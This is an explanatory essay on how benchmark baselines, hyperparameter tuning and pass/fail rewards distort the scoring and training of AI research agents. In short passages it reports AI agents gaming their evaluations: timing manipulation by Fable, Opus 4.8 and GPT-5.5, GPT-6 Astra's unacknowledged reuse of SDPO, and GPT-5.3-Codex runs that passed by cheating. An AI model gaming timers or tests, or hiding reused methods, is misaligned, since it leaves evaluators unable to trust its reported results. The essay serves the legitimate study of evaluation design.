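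The percentages also included invalid gains. Fable had moved part of the work outside the timed section, searched for unusually fast machines and let the chip cool before timing began. When the experimenters removed such changes and ran its best program 200 times, the improvement shrank to 7.6%. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also tried to change what the timer measured, so their figures may be too high. Most of their gain came from shortening a training schedule that the experimenters had lengthened to make the baseline reliable.

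Fable's valid 7.6% came mainly from progressive resizing, which means training on small images first and full-sized ones later. This technique was already common in contests on ImageNet, a larger image collection, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR-10 programs. The agent found a known idea that would work in a new place and got it to work, which is a real contribution, though smaller than inventing the idea. Opus 4.8 had listed the same technique among its candidates but dropped it on the mistaken assumption that airbench already used it.

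The experimenters first considered starting every model from a simple, slow network. They found that this would partly test memory, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had memorised all of airbench and Fable had memorised the whole Hiverge program. If Fable had started from airbench, it could have cut the published time from 2.59 to 1.98 seconds, or 24%, by writing out the Hiverge program from memory. This would have matched the other models' scores without running any experiments.

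### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation a method needs for a given result. Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated that it improves about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes their approach, which joins the scores from many benchmarks into one scale, as an early attempt. If the improvement compounds evenly, four months bring a factor of

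$$6^{4/12} \approx 1.8$$

The median model in the vLLM comparison gained far less than that from software updates over a similar period. So for a task such as training a language model, new methods could make a baseline out of date much faster than new software does.

A baseline for a small task may go out of date more slowly than this. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates the improvement at the NanoGPT speedrun's scale to be about 1.6× a year, or 1.17× in four months. The rate is lower partly because some of the most important innovations save more computation in large models than in small ones, and none of the speedrun's techniques is clearly one of these. The speedrun also fixes the training text, which excludes progress from better data. Including a rough estimate of that progress raises the figure to about 2.2× a year.

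The 1.6× figure spreads a gain of roughly 30× over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, but contestants made that gain in the 22 months up to March 2026, a rate of about 6.5× a year. They could move so quickly at first because llm.c reproduced a model from 2019, and researchers had published many improvements since then. A baseline's age therefore depends on its methods as well as its recording date. A designer who writes a 2019-style program in 2024 gives an agent five years of published improvements to apply on the first day.

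Baselines for small tasks can also go out of date faster than those for large models. A run that takes minutes allows thousands of attempts, and a public leaderboard encourages people to make them. Contestants also find settings and shortcuts that work only at one model size, so the record can improve without large-scale training improving as much. Jordan accepts that some of the speedrun's methods are unlikely to scale.

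Baselines also age unevenly. The speedrun record improved 15-fold in its first eight months and then barely moved for about half a year. Brunborg's single step in October 2026 equalled a year of improvement at the sixfold rate. A designer can use an average rate to estimate roughly how stale a typical baseline may be, but not to correct the score of a particular task.

### Keeping known methods out of the score

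MLS-Bench, a benchmark for machine-learning research, includes as a baseline the strongest known method its designers could reproduce, so an agent gains nothing by only remembering that method. The CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that this works. Once the Hiverge program was the baseline, models gained nothing by remembering it, and two of the three made no progress. In training, however, a baseline this strong makes a pass/fail reward more likely to give every attempt zero.

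A strong baseline also covers only the methods that its designer knows and can run. Fable still earned credit against one for progressive resizing, a technique from a neighbouring contest. A baseline also stops being the strongest when someone publishes a better one. The 39.9-second NanoGPT program would have been the best known baseline until 28 October 2026, but after that it would have taken almost six times as long as the best known program. Scoring against the current record would avoid this problem, but the scale would keep changing.

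ResearchGym instead withholds the method of a published paper. The agent has to improve on the earlier methods, and the designer can compare its result with the paper's, which people have actually achieved. However, the model may have memorized the method during training, in which case removing it from the task's files and cutting off internet access won't hide it. The models in the CIFAR-10 experiment had no internet access, yet they had memorized complete programs. Zhao and colleagues' tasks without hints have the same weakness, because the missing answer to each one has been public since early 2025 or earlier.

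A paper newer than the model's training data gives stronger protection. InnovationEval, the test behind Owen and Bye's 15% result, used a paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Fable 5 found no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous estimate, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the methods had similar running times and Sol's no longer benefited from near-identical reruns, which let chance inflate the result.

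Even that 15% is doubtful evidence of discovery, because Owen and Bye concluded that Sol had apparently copied earlier methods it had access to. When a test uses a recent paper, the agent can't recall that paper's answer, but it can still earn credit for older techniques the baseline lacks. The test also used only one paper, so we can infer little from it about how agents would do on other research problems.

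The task lost its protection before the write-up was finished, because OpenAI and Anthropic had by then released GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Both models showed signs of having memorised the paper's details. Astra partly reimplemented SDPO and got the highest score of any model. It didn't mention the method in its account of the work, although it had searched the starting code for the name. It still fell short of the original result, as did a model that was given the paper's text. The task now tested whether models could implement a known method rather than invent one, although its baseline and formula had not changed.

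Keeping the tasks secret can delay this. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design and interpret experiments on eight research problems. It keeps the problems private so that later models can't learn the solutions, but those models can still learn newly published techniques that could produce them. The baseline for each task is the best attempt among at least two human experts, who could use only what they knew at the time. Claude Opus 5.5 already matches this baseline with less than half the experimental computation. A later model could widen that lead just by using a technique published after the experts finished.

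## How little tuning by the designer distorts the reward

A baseline can also be weak when its designer records it. Programs that train models depend on hyperparameters, which are numbers set before training starts. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, the batch size sets how many examples go into a step, and weight decay sets how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero. Tuning means running the program with different values and keeping the ones that work best. Each trial requires a training run, so a designer with dozens of tasks to prepare may stop after a few. An agent working on a single task can keep tuning until its budget runs out.

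### The best of n trials

Suppose that each trial uses randomly chosen settings and gives a result between 0, the worst possible, and 1, the best that this program can do, with every value in between equally likely. The best of $n$ independent trials is below $x$ only if all $n$ of them are, which has probability $x^n$. The expected best result is therefore

$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = 1 - \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

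A designer who runs 4 trials can expect a best result of 0.80, and an agent that runs 99 can expect 0.99. The agent's result is 1.24 times the baseline's only because it drew from the same distribution more often, not because it had a better idea. If the task instead measures the distance from a perfect result, the agent has cut that distance from 0.20 to 0.01, a factor of 20.

The agent's advantage shrinks quickly as the designer runs more trials. With 24 trials the designer can expect 0.96, so an agent with 99 trials can expect to gain only 0.03. Improvement can slow similarly in real searches. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) describes searches of up to 200 trials for algorithms that learn control tasks, and most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50. On tasks with continuous controls, however, the ranking of the algorithms took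 longer to settle than their scores did. A few dozen trials may be enough for a decent baseline but too few to show which of two methods is better.

### Eleven optimizers with equal tuning

Developers have most often used the AdamW optimizer to train language models, so inventors of new optimizers usually compare theirs against it. Many have claimed that theirs is 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026, first released in September 2025) tested whether weak baselines explain these claims. Several earlier comparisons had used AdamW with settings from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Changing only the learning rate made that baseline up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

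Wen and colleagues then tuned 11 optimizers, including AdamW, with the same procedure. They varied one hyperparameter at a time over a fixed list of values, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no new value did. They ran the full procedure for six combinations of model size and amount of training text. For six more, they searched only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with scale. They predicted good settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters from the smaller runs. They measured speedup as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needed.

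| Optimizer | Earlier claim | Against well-tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Soap | 1.4× | about 1.3× on small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Muon | 2× | about 1.3× on small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Mars | 2× | less than 1.2× on average |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | less than 1.2× on average |
| Sophia | 2× | no significant speedup below 0.5 billion parameters |

No optimizer exceeded a 1.4× speedup over AdamW at any model size. The Soap paper had made the most accurate speedup claim and was one of the few to tune AdamW separately.

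The loss of a language model falls so slowly with computation that small tuning errors turn into large apparent speedups. If the loss $L$ is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the computation used, then a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in computation of

$$\frac{dC}{C} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{dL}{L}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, a low estimate for language models, settings that raise the baseline's loss by 2% make the baseline appear to need about 40% more computation.

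This calculation comes from *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), in which Qiu, Chen and colleagues dispute the fall to 1.1×. They adjusted the learning rate and weight decay to the model's size by rules derived for each optimizer. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect scaling, the advantage quickly vanished as the models grew. Poor tuning can therefore hide a real gain as well as create a false one, depending on whether the new optimizer or the baseline is poorly tuned. Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but the check they describe was for AdamW. The two studies also used different amounts of training text, so the disagreement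 between 1.1× and 1.4× remains open, though neither result supports 2×.

### A well-tuned AdamW in second place

AlgoPerf is a public benchmark of training algorithms that measures how long each takes to reach a target result on fixed hardware. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled et al., 2026) reports a round with 13 entries and nine training tasks, in which each entry had to use one set of hyperparameters for all nine. The second-place entry was nominally AdEMAMix, which extends AdamW with a longer memory of past training steps. The entry's settings phased this memory in gradually over 500,000 steps. The tasks last between about 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so the longer memory hardly came into use, and the entry was in effect a very well-tuned AdamW.

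A version of AdEMAMix that did use its longer memory finished twelfth, with a score of 0.25 against 0.52. The idea has some merit, since this version reached the target on the language-modelling task in 27% of the allowed time, compared with 38% for the baseline. But it has seven hyperparameters to AdamW's five, and Kasimbeg and colleagues found no single set of values that suited all nine tasks.

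They also ran 100 random configurations of each of four optimizers on every task. The scores in the table are the time limit divided by the time to reach the target, averaged over the nine tasks, and a configuration that scores 0.2 or less counts as a failure. NAdamW is a close relative of AdamW.

| Optimizer | Configurations that failed | Best single configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task |
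|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| NAdamW | 70% | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 71% | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 |

Which optimizer wins depends on how much tuning is allowed. NAdamW wins if one configuration has to serve every task, and Muon wins clearly if each task gets its own. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo is expected to win because almost none of its configurations fail.

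The failure rates also suggest that the uniform model is too optimistic about designers' tuning. If a designer tried four random configurations, all four would fail about a quarter of the time with NAdamW and about half the time with AdEMAMix. A careful designer would do better by starting from published values, but those values suit the task and model size they were chosen for.

### What the reward then teaches

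If an AdamW baseline still has Wen and colleagues' twofold gain left in it, an agent that changes the learning rate earns 2×. An agent that replaces AdamW with Muon, one of the best optimizer ideas of recent years, would deserve about 1.3× on a small model. Reinforcement learning would therefore teach the model to favor changing the learning rate. The NanoGPT speedrun began similarly. Its first new record combined a tuned learning rate with one change to the model and was worth 1.43×, while introducing Muon was worth 1.26×.

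A poorly tuned baseline also makes it harder to tell which idea is better. Suppose one attempt's idea multiplies the score by 1.1 and another's by 1.2, and tuning multiplies each score by a further factor, equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2 depending on which settings the agent happened to try. The better idea then scores higher only 62% of the time. If the baseline comes with good settings, so that the tuning factor ranges only from 1 to 1.1, the better idea scores higher more than 99% of the time. Averaging over many attempts would eventually reveal the better idea in the first case too, but each attempt requires a training run.

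Some evidence suggests that training on measured results narrows what a model tries. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas and rewarded it based on the results of running them. The average reward rose, but the best reward in each round of training did not. The model had converged on two simple proposals, swapping one standard normalization layer for another and using an exponential moving average. Both are safe changes, as tuning is, though neither is strictly tuning. Ideas that the model had reasoned about for longer were less likely to run at all.

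Agents may also stick to tuning when it raises their scores only slightly. Chi and colleagues classified 263 submissions to AI4AI-Bench by what they changed. 141 changed only the run's length, hyperparameters, choice of checkpoint or number of trainable weights, while the other 122 changed how the model learns. On a scale where the unmodified code scores 0.1 and the best possible result scores 1, the submissions that only tuned the run averaged 0.126, and those that changed the learning method averaged 0.226. Stronger systems changed the learning method more often, so the gap doesn't measure how much a given agent would gain by doing so.

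### When the baseline is too strong

A designer could respond by tuning the baseline as hard as possible. With a pass/fail reward this creates the opposite problem, especially early in training. If a beginner agent beats the baseline in 1% of its attempts and makes 16 attempts at a task, all 16 fail with probability

$$0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$$

The model learns nothing from such a group. At a success rate of 0.1%, the share of these groups rises to 98%. Even a baseline without extra tuning can be hard to beat. In AI4AI-Bench, 124 of the 290 attempts scored below the unmodified code.

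Exactly where a demanding target is set can also decide which method looks best. In AlgoPerf, an entry that narrowly misses the target on a task gets no credit for that task. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made all targets 12% easier, Muon rose from sixth place to first. The same percentage makes a bigger difference on some tasks than on others, so this doesn't prove that Muon should have ranked first, but it had clearly come close to the original targets on many tasks without getting any credit.

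What a beginner needs is credit for partial progress, and a designer can give that without weakening the baseline. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on the NanoGPT speedrun, where the main reward depends on the time taken to reach a loss of 3.28. The reward has an additional term,

$$w\,(3.28 - L)$$

where $L$ is the loss the program reaches and $w$ a fixed weight. This term can rank two programs that both miss the target. Plain speedup has the same advantage for kernels, since a correct kernel at 0.6× still earns more than one at 0.4×. The price is that an agent can collect reward for getting closer to a result that anyone could have by leaving the baseline alone.

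### Giving the baseline the agent's budget

AI4AI-Bench gives the original code the same hardware and twelve-hour limit as the agent's version, so an agent can't win just by using a faster chip or running longer. But the two versions aren't equally tuned, because the agent has four hours to adapt the settings to this hardware and time limit, while the original code keeps the settings its developers chose for their own circumstances. Of the 263 submissions, 253 changed how long the program trains or how often it saves its progress.

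Equal treatment would mean tuning the baseline with all the resources the agent has. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, come close to this. They asked agents to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, with eight H200 chips for twelve hours. On six, they ran a control in which the same agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had the same resources but could only search over hyperparameters. They also recorded whether the original researchers had tuned each model.

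| Benchmark | Baseline tuned by its developers | Improvement, agent unrestricted | Improvement, tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART-Eval (DNA sequences) | no | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | no | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| ATAT (astronomical events) | yes | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | yes | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | yes | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| PFDelta (power grids) | yes | 47.9% | 4.6% |

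The unrestricted figures are averages of four runs. Tuning alone recovered almost half of the gain on the two untuned baselines and about a tenth on three of the four tuned ones. On the fourth, ATAT, the total gain is too small to calculate a meaningful share. Six benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, but this is the pattern we would expect if earlier tuning removes the easy part of the reward.

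Some gains remained in the control even with a tuned baseline. The large gain on Mars-Bench came mainly from replacing an object detector with another well-known one, so the problem of published techniques remains. On PFDelta, two of the four runs rewrote the training objective around the physics of the task and reached about 65%, while the other two stayed near 30%. Because the baseline was already tuned, it was possible to see that the higher results involved something other than tuning.

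A competition can require equal tuning. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first AlgoPerf contest. In one part of the contest, every entry had five trials per task, with settings drawn from a range that the entrant had specified in advance. The organisers had tuned the baseline for the same rules. The winner, a version of Shampoo, still trained about 28% faster than the baseline on average, so a good idea can beat a baseline that is tuned equally well.

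Tuning every method equally takes a lot of compute. The procedure repeated the five trials five times to reduce the effect of chance, and scoring one entry took about 3,500 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. A small number of trials, even if equal for everyone, favours methods that work with almost any settings, as DiLoCo's results showed. The baseline's tuning budget may match an agent's now, but a later developer may give its agent ten times as many trials.

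### Stating how much tuning went in

An easier remedy is to publish the tuning effort along with the baseline. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposes reporting the expected best result for each number of random trials, instead of only the best result found, which needs no further experiments. Suppose four trials gave 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Averaging the better result from each of the six possible pairs gives 0.73, an estimate of the best result someone with only two trials should expect. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), which examines such estimates, illustrates why they matter with the language model RoBERTa, which got stronger results than its predecessor BERT partly because its developers had a larger tuning budget.

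Such a curve lets a reader compare an agent's result with what the same number of random trials on the original program would have produced, but only up to the number of trials the designer ran. Four trials can't reliably predict the best result of 99, which is the comparison needed for a long-running agent. The agent also chooses each trial after seeing the last, so its trials aren't random. Publishing the designer's tuning effort doesn't change the reward unless the developer builds the curve into the formula.

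Many researchers still don't report their tuning effort in a way that can be compared across papers. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimizers, lists differences in tuning effort among the reasons it is hard to tell whether an optimizer is better or was just better tuned.

### Making tuning the skill under test

*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead measures tuning deliberately. Each of its 30 tasks starts from a working research repository and a first run with fixed settings. The agent then changes the hyperparameters five times, seeing the results and logs of all earlier runs before each change. It can't edit the code, and each run uses about a tenth of the original training budget. The score is scaled so that 0 matches the first run and 1 matches the result reported by the repository or its paper, and it is limited to the range from −1 to 1.

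Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest of the 12 agents, with 0.41, and improved on the first run in 23 of the 30 tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 0.31. Three conventional search methods scored between −0.11 and 0.02. When Huai and colleagues hid results of intermediate runs from a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, its score fell from 0.15 to 0.05, which suggests it had been learning from its experiments as well as recalling sensible values.

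The wide margin over conventional search comes partly from the scoring rule, which counts the fifth result rather than the best of the five. Random search doesn't improve from one trial to the next, so its fifth result is just another random draw. In the uniform model, that draw averages 0.5, while the best of five averages 0.83. The rule suits an agent that refines its settings step by step, but it gives random search no benefit from repeated trials. A benchmark limited to hyperparameters also can't reward any other kind of idea.

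### Does tuning deserve its reward?

One could object that rewarding agents for tuning is not a distortion, since tuning is ordinary research work, it makes the program faster or more accurate, and developers want agents that do it well. Agents may even tune too little. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), explicit advice on tuning improved the agent AIDE's scores on seven of nine machine-learning competitions, with the largest gains where its earlier scores had left the most room for improvement. New ideas need tuning too. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, so an agent that tested Lion with AdamW's settings might wrongly discard it.

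All of this supports rewarding tuning, but an undertuned baseline is a poor way to do it. The size of the reward depends on how much tuning the designer left undone, so equally competent searches might earn 2× on one task and 1.05× on the next. An undertuned baseline also rewards the agent for trials that a simple search program could have run. A fairer measure of tuning skill is the number of trials random search would need to match the agent's result. In the uniform model, an agent that reaches 0.96 in nine trials has done what would take random search 24.

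The agent should be free to tune its own ideas, and the baseline should have been tuned just as carefully. In the earlier example, a program takes 100 seconds as first written and 60 seconds when well tuned. If an agent gets it down to 50 seconds on the first day, the 2× speedup could be 1.67× from tuning multiplied by 1.2× from something else. A developer can decide to reward both parts, but has to measure the 60-second tuned time first.

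## What a reward cannot distinguish once the reference is passed

Suppose the designer of that program does measure the 60-second tuned time and uses it as the reference. Under a capped or pass/fail score, an agent then earns 1 whether its program takes 60, 50, 25 or 5 seconds. The evaluator still times every program, but below 60 seconds the reward no longer depends on the time.

On a leaderboard this produces ties. In reinforcement learning it removes the differences that the model learns from.

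### Four runs with the same reward

Baronio and colleagues trained Kevin with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts at one task and divides by the spread. An attempt with reward $r_i$ therefore gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. (The denominator is zero too, so programmers usually add a tiny constant to it.)

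If four correct runs are 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 4 times as fast as the reference, a pass threshold of 1× gives each a reward of 1. The mean is therefore 1, and all four advantages are 0. A log-speedup reward instead gives each run the base-2 logarithm of its speedup, so every doubling of speed adds 1. The mean is then 0.93 and the standard deviation is 0.69.

| Speed relative to the reference | Reward, bar at 1× | Advantage | Log-speedup reward | Advantage |
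|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1 | 0 | 0.14 | −1.15 |
| 1.5× | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | −0.50 |
| 2× | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 4× | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.55 |

Training with the log reward moves the model towards what it did in the 4× run and away from what it did in the two slowest runs, even though both beat the reference. With the pass bar, the 4× run does not change the model, although the group took just as much computation.

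The log reward also makes the baseline's age irrelevant within such a group. A different baseline multiplies all four speedups by the same factor, which adds the same amount to each logarithm. Subtracting the mean then removes that amount.

Under a pass bar, a group that includes a failure still provides a training signal. If one run in four fails, its advantage is −1.73 and each of the others gets 0.58, whether it ran at 1.1× or 4×. The model learns to avoid failing but not to be faster. A capped score has the same effect when one run falls just short of the cap. Rewards of 0.9, 1, 1 and 1 produce the same advantages as 0, 1, 1 and 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap.

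This can make a model cautious. Suppose it can choose between a safe edit that always gives 1.1× and a bolder kernel that gives 4× but is incorrect one time in ten. Under the pass bar, the safe edit earns 1 on average and the bold kernel 0.9, so training favours the safe edit. Under the log reward, with 0 for an incorrect kernel, the safe edit earns 0.14 and the bold kernel 1.8.

Failures also become rarer as the model improves. The previous section showed that a model that beats the reference in 1% of its attempts learns nothing from 85% of its groups of 16. The same is true of a model that beats it in 99% of attempts, because all 16 then pass with probability $0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$. A developer can skip the groups in which every attempt passes and use the computation for harder tasks, but the model still learns nothing from how far it beat the reference.

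### Scoring the same runs again

How much this matters depends on how often agents beat their references. Dong and colleagues measured it by taking runs that other researchers had already released and scoring them again under different rules. They used every benchmark they could find that publishes a measured quantity for each run on each task, which came to five:

- ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests with no perfect answer, where entrants compete for the best score. The reference is the median human contestant.
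- In SWE-fficiency, the reference is the speedup of an expert's patch. Dong and colleagues kept the 430 tasks on which the expert gained at least 1.2×.
- AlgoTune asks for faster versions of numerical programs. The reference is an existing solver, and a pass requires a speedup of 1.1× over it.
- MLE-bench uses machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle and officially grades by medals. The reference is a gold medal.
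- METR's set of tasks compares agents with a person who attempted the same task.

They scored the runs on each benchmark in three ways. The first was pass/fail. The second was a capped score, which adds partial credit for results below the reference. The third gave 0 for a baseline result and 1 for matching the reference, then kept rising for better results up to a limit of 3.

To compare the rules, they counted how many statistically distinct tiers each one produced among the top ten models. Going down the ranking, a model starts a new tier if it is significantly worse than the top model in the current tier, and the test keeps the chance of any false split at about 5%. They also calculated a saturation index $S = e^{-R^2}$, where $R$ grows with the gap between the first and fifth models relative to how much that gap varies from task to task. An $S$ near 1 means the differences among the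 top five are within noise, and an $S$ near 0 means the top five are clearly separated. The table gives the number of tiers, with $S$ in brackets.

| Benchmark | Models | Runs above the reference | Pass/fail | Capped | Credit above the reference | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 145 | 47.8% | 1 (1.00) | 1 (0.93) | 3 (0.03) | 3 (0.07) |
| SWE-fficiency | 7 | 36.3% | 4 (0.10) | 5 (0.01) | 4 (0.02) | 1 (0.95) |
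| AlgoTune | 18 | 70.6% | 2 (0.63) | 2 (0.88) | 3 (0.58) | 2 (0.51) |
| METR | 20 | 3.7% | 3 (0.51) | 3 (0.55) | – | same as pass/fail |
| MLE-bench | 27 | 10.8% | 4 (0.10) | 3 (0.52) | 3 (0.73) | same as pass/fail |

The clearest result comes from ALE-Bench, whose official continuous score splits the top ten models into three tiers. With pass/fail scoring against the median human as the reference, five models pass 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten fall into a single tier. Partial credit below the reference doesn't restore the tiers, because the best models rarely score below it. When Dong and colleagues kept pass/fail below the reference and gave credit only for the margin above it, all three tiers returned, so the missing information was entirely in those margins. Forty tasks are few for this kind of test, and the third tier is less certain than the second. Across random resamples of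 the tasks, pass/fail always gave one tier, while the score with credit above the reference gave at least two in 99.6% of cases.

The same change helped less or did harm on the other benchmarks. In AlgoTune, 70.6% of runs beat the reference, the largest share of the five benchmarks, but giving credit above it added only one tier and barely changed $S$. So even when many runs beat the reference, the margin may not separate the best models.

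On SWE-fficiency, giving partial credit below the reference helped most, while extending the score above it again lost a tier. The official score is continuous but did worst. It is a harmonic mean, and Chen and colleagues found that a handful of failed tasks outweighed everything else in it. Removing a cap therefore achieves little if the averaging hides the differences.

On MLE-bench, pass/fail scoring already separated four tiers, and giving credit for results above the reference reduced them to three. Kaggle's metrics have heavy tails, so a few extreme results blurred the comparison. On METR's tasks, agents seldom beat the human and the released results were capped, so Dong and colleagues couldn't test credit above the reference. They conclude that the margin above the reference is informative mainly where pass/fail no longer separates the agents. The evidence for this is strong on ALE-Bench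 and weak elsewhere.

### What the discarded numbers contained

Most benchmarks don't release the quantity they measure, so Dong and colleagues also produced new data. They took 13 of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks whose tests compare a quantity with a threshold, and changed the tests only to print that quantity. Each of four models attempted every task three times, and the 156 runs cost about $115.

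Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied when graded pass/fail. On a task to speed up a portfolio calculation, every run by these three models passed, but Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9×, while the other two reached 1.3×, about the level of the reference solution. If these tests had been used as training rewards, Opus 5's 10.9× program would have received the same reward as the 1.3× ones. On a task to recover a damaged neural network, the models' median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60. Across all the tasks, 69% of the passing runs beat the reference.

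The printed numbers were less useful for ranking the models overall. They separated four of the six pairs of models, while pass/fail separated three, and the additional pair (Opus 5 and Gemini) could no longer be told apart when Dong and colleagues looked only at passing runs. With three attempts per task, the differences on single tasks are better established than any overall ranking. The numbers also helped with spotting cheating, as two runs by a fourth model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had passed by cheating and both had printed numbers that stood out.

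Some ties come from errors in the tests rather than from a ceiling. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the top ten agents form a single tier within 3.6 percentage points of each other. Even together they solve only 91% of the tasks, so they haven't reached the ceiling. But stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted fixes, an error larger than the 0.2 to 0.4 points that typically separate neighbouring agents. A bug fix also has no running time or contest score that could earn extra credit, so changing the scale would not help, though better tests or more tasks would.

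### Why a higher bar moves the problem

Raising the threshold when every run passes restores only some of the signal. In the group of four runs above, a threshold of 3× would give the 4× run an advantage of 1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. But the model would then learn nothing about the difference between 1.1× and 2×, and an earlier version of it whose best run reached 2× would get a reward of zero on all four runs.

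In general, if each attempt clears the bar with probability $p$, a group of 16 contains both passes and failures with probability

$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

This is 15% at $p = 0.01$, 81% at $p = 0.1$ and almost 100% at $p = 0.5$, then falls symmetrically to 81% at $p = 0.9$ and 15% at $p = 0.99$. A bar therefore works as a reward only over a limited range of ability, and raising it shifts that range upwards without widening it.

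ALE-Bench shows the same pattern across generations of models. A contest score can be compared with any threshold, so Dong and colleagues could test higher thresholds without building a new benchmark. They split 141 models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later.

| Scoring rule | Tiers, earlier models | Zero on every task, earlier | Tiers, later models | Zero on every task, later |
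|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar at the median human | 1 | 9% | 1 | 0% |
| Bar at the contest winner | 1 | 89% | 2 | 73% |
| Bar that best separates the earlier models | 2 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Different bar for each task | 1 | 4% | 1 | 0% |
| Six bars for each task | 2 | 0% | 3 | 0% |
| Capped score | 2 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Credit above the reference, up to 3 | 2 | 0% | 3 | 0% |

The contest-winner bar separates the best of the later models, but it gives 89% of the earlier models and 73% of the later ones zero on all 40 tasks. Its ranking of the earlier models also agrees poorly with their official contest ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.89 for the median-human bar. A bar chosen to separate the earlier models does so, but it ties the top ten later models. Setting each task's bar where half the earlier models pass doesn't help either.

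A reward with several thresholds per task can distinguish between runs, because a run that clears four of six thresholds earns more than one that clears two. As the number of thresholds grows, the reward approaches a continuous score.

The table is limited to a single benchmark, and Dong and colleagues had to estimate the release dates of 63 of the later models. Among the 32 with verified dates, pass/fail scoring still produced one tier and the extended score produced three. They also tested higher bars only on the same tasks. A new version of a benchmark normally adds harder tasks too, and those may separate models that the old tasks could not.

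The limited range is a bigger problem for training than for a leaderboard. A benchmark's maintainers can replace a bar between model generations, but a model in training may go from rarely passing to almost always passing within one run. A developer who relies on a single bar would have to keep moving it during training, which would make the average reward hard to interpret.

Agents can eventually outscore even the human winner of a contest. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) covers one ALE-Bench contest where the aim is to enclose as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. One group of agents averaged a higher score than the winning human solution, and GPT-6 Astra scored higher still.

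### Anthropic's internal research tasks

Models passed the references in Anthropic's own tests of research ability within about a year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes a suite of machine-learning tasks, most of which came with an expert's reference solution. The tasks included speeding up a kernel, forecasting a time series, training a simulated four-legged robot and writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. Anthropic used the suite to rule out dangerous levels of ability, because a model that failed these tasks was unlikely to be able to speed up AI research by much.

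In one task, the model had to speed up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. The threshold was an average speedup of 4×, which the expert's solution had reached. According to later cards, a 4× speedup corresponds to four to eight hours of skilled human work.

The table shows the results up to April 2026. The last column applies the logarithmic version of Dong and colleagues' score to the average speedups, with 1× as the baseline and 4× as the reference. A 4× speedup scores 1, 16× scores 2 and 64× scores 3.

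| Model | Average speedup | Pass at 4× | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99× | no | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | yes | 2.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34× | yes | 2.54 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.91× | yes | 2.85 |

The last three models score the same under the pass bar, although the best of them made the program more than three times as fast as the first of the three did. Opus 4 had beaten 4× in its best runs but not on average, so the bar was informative for roughly one generation of models.

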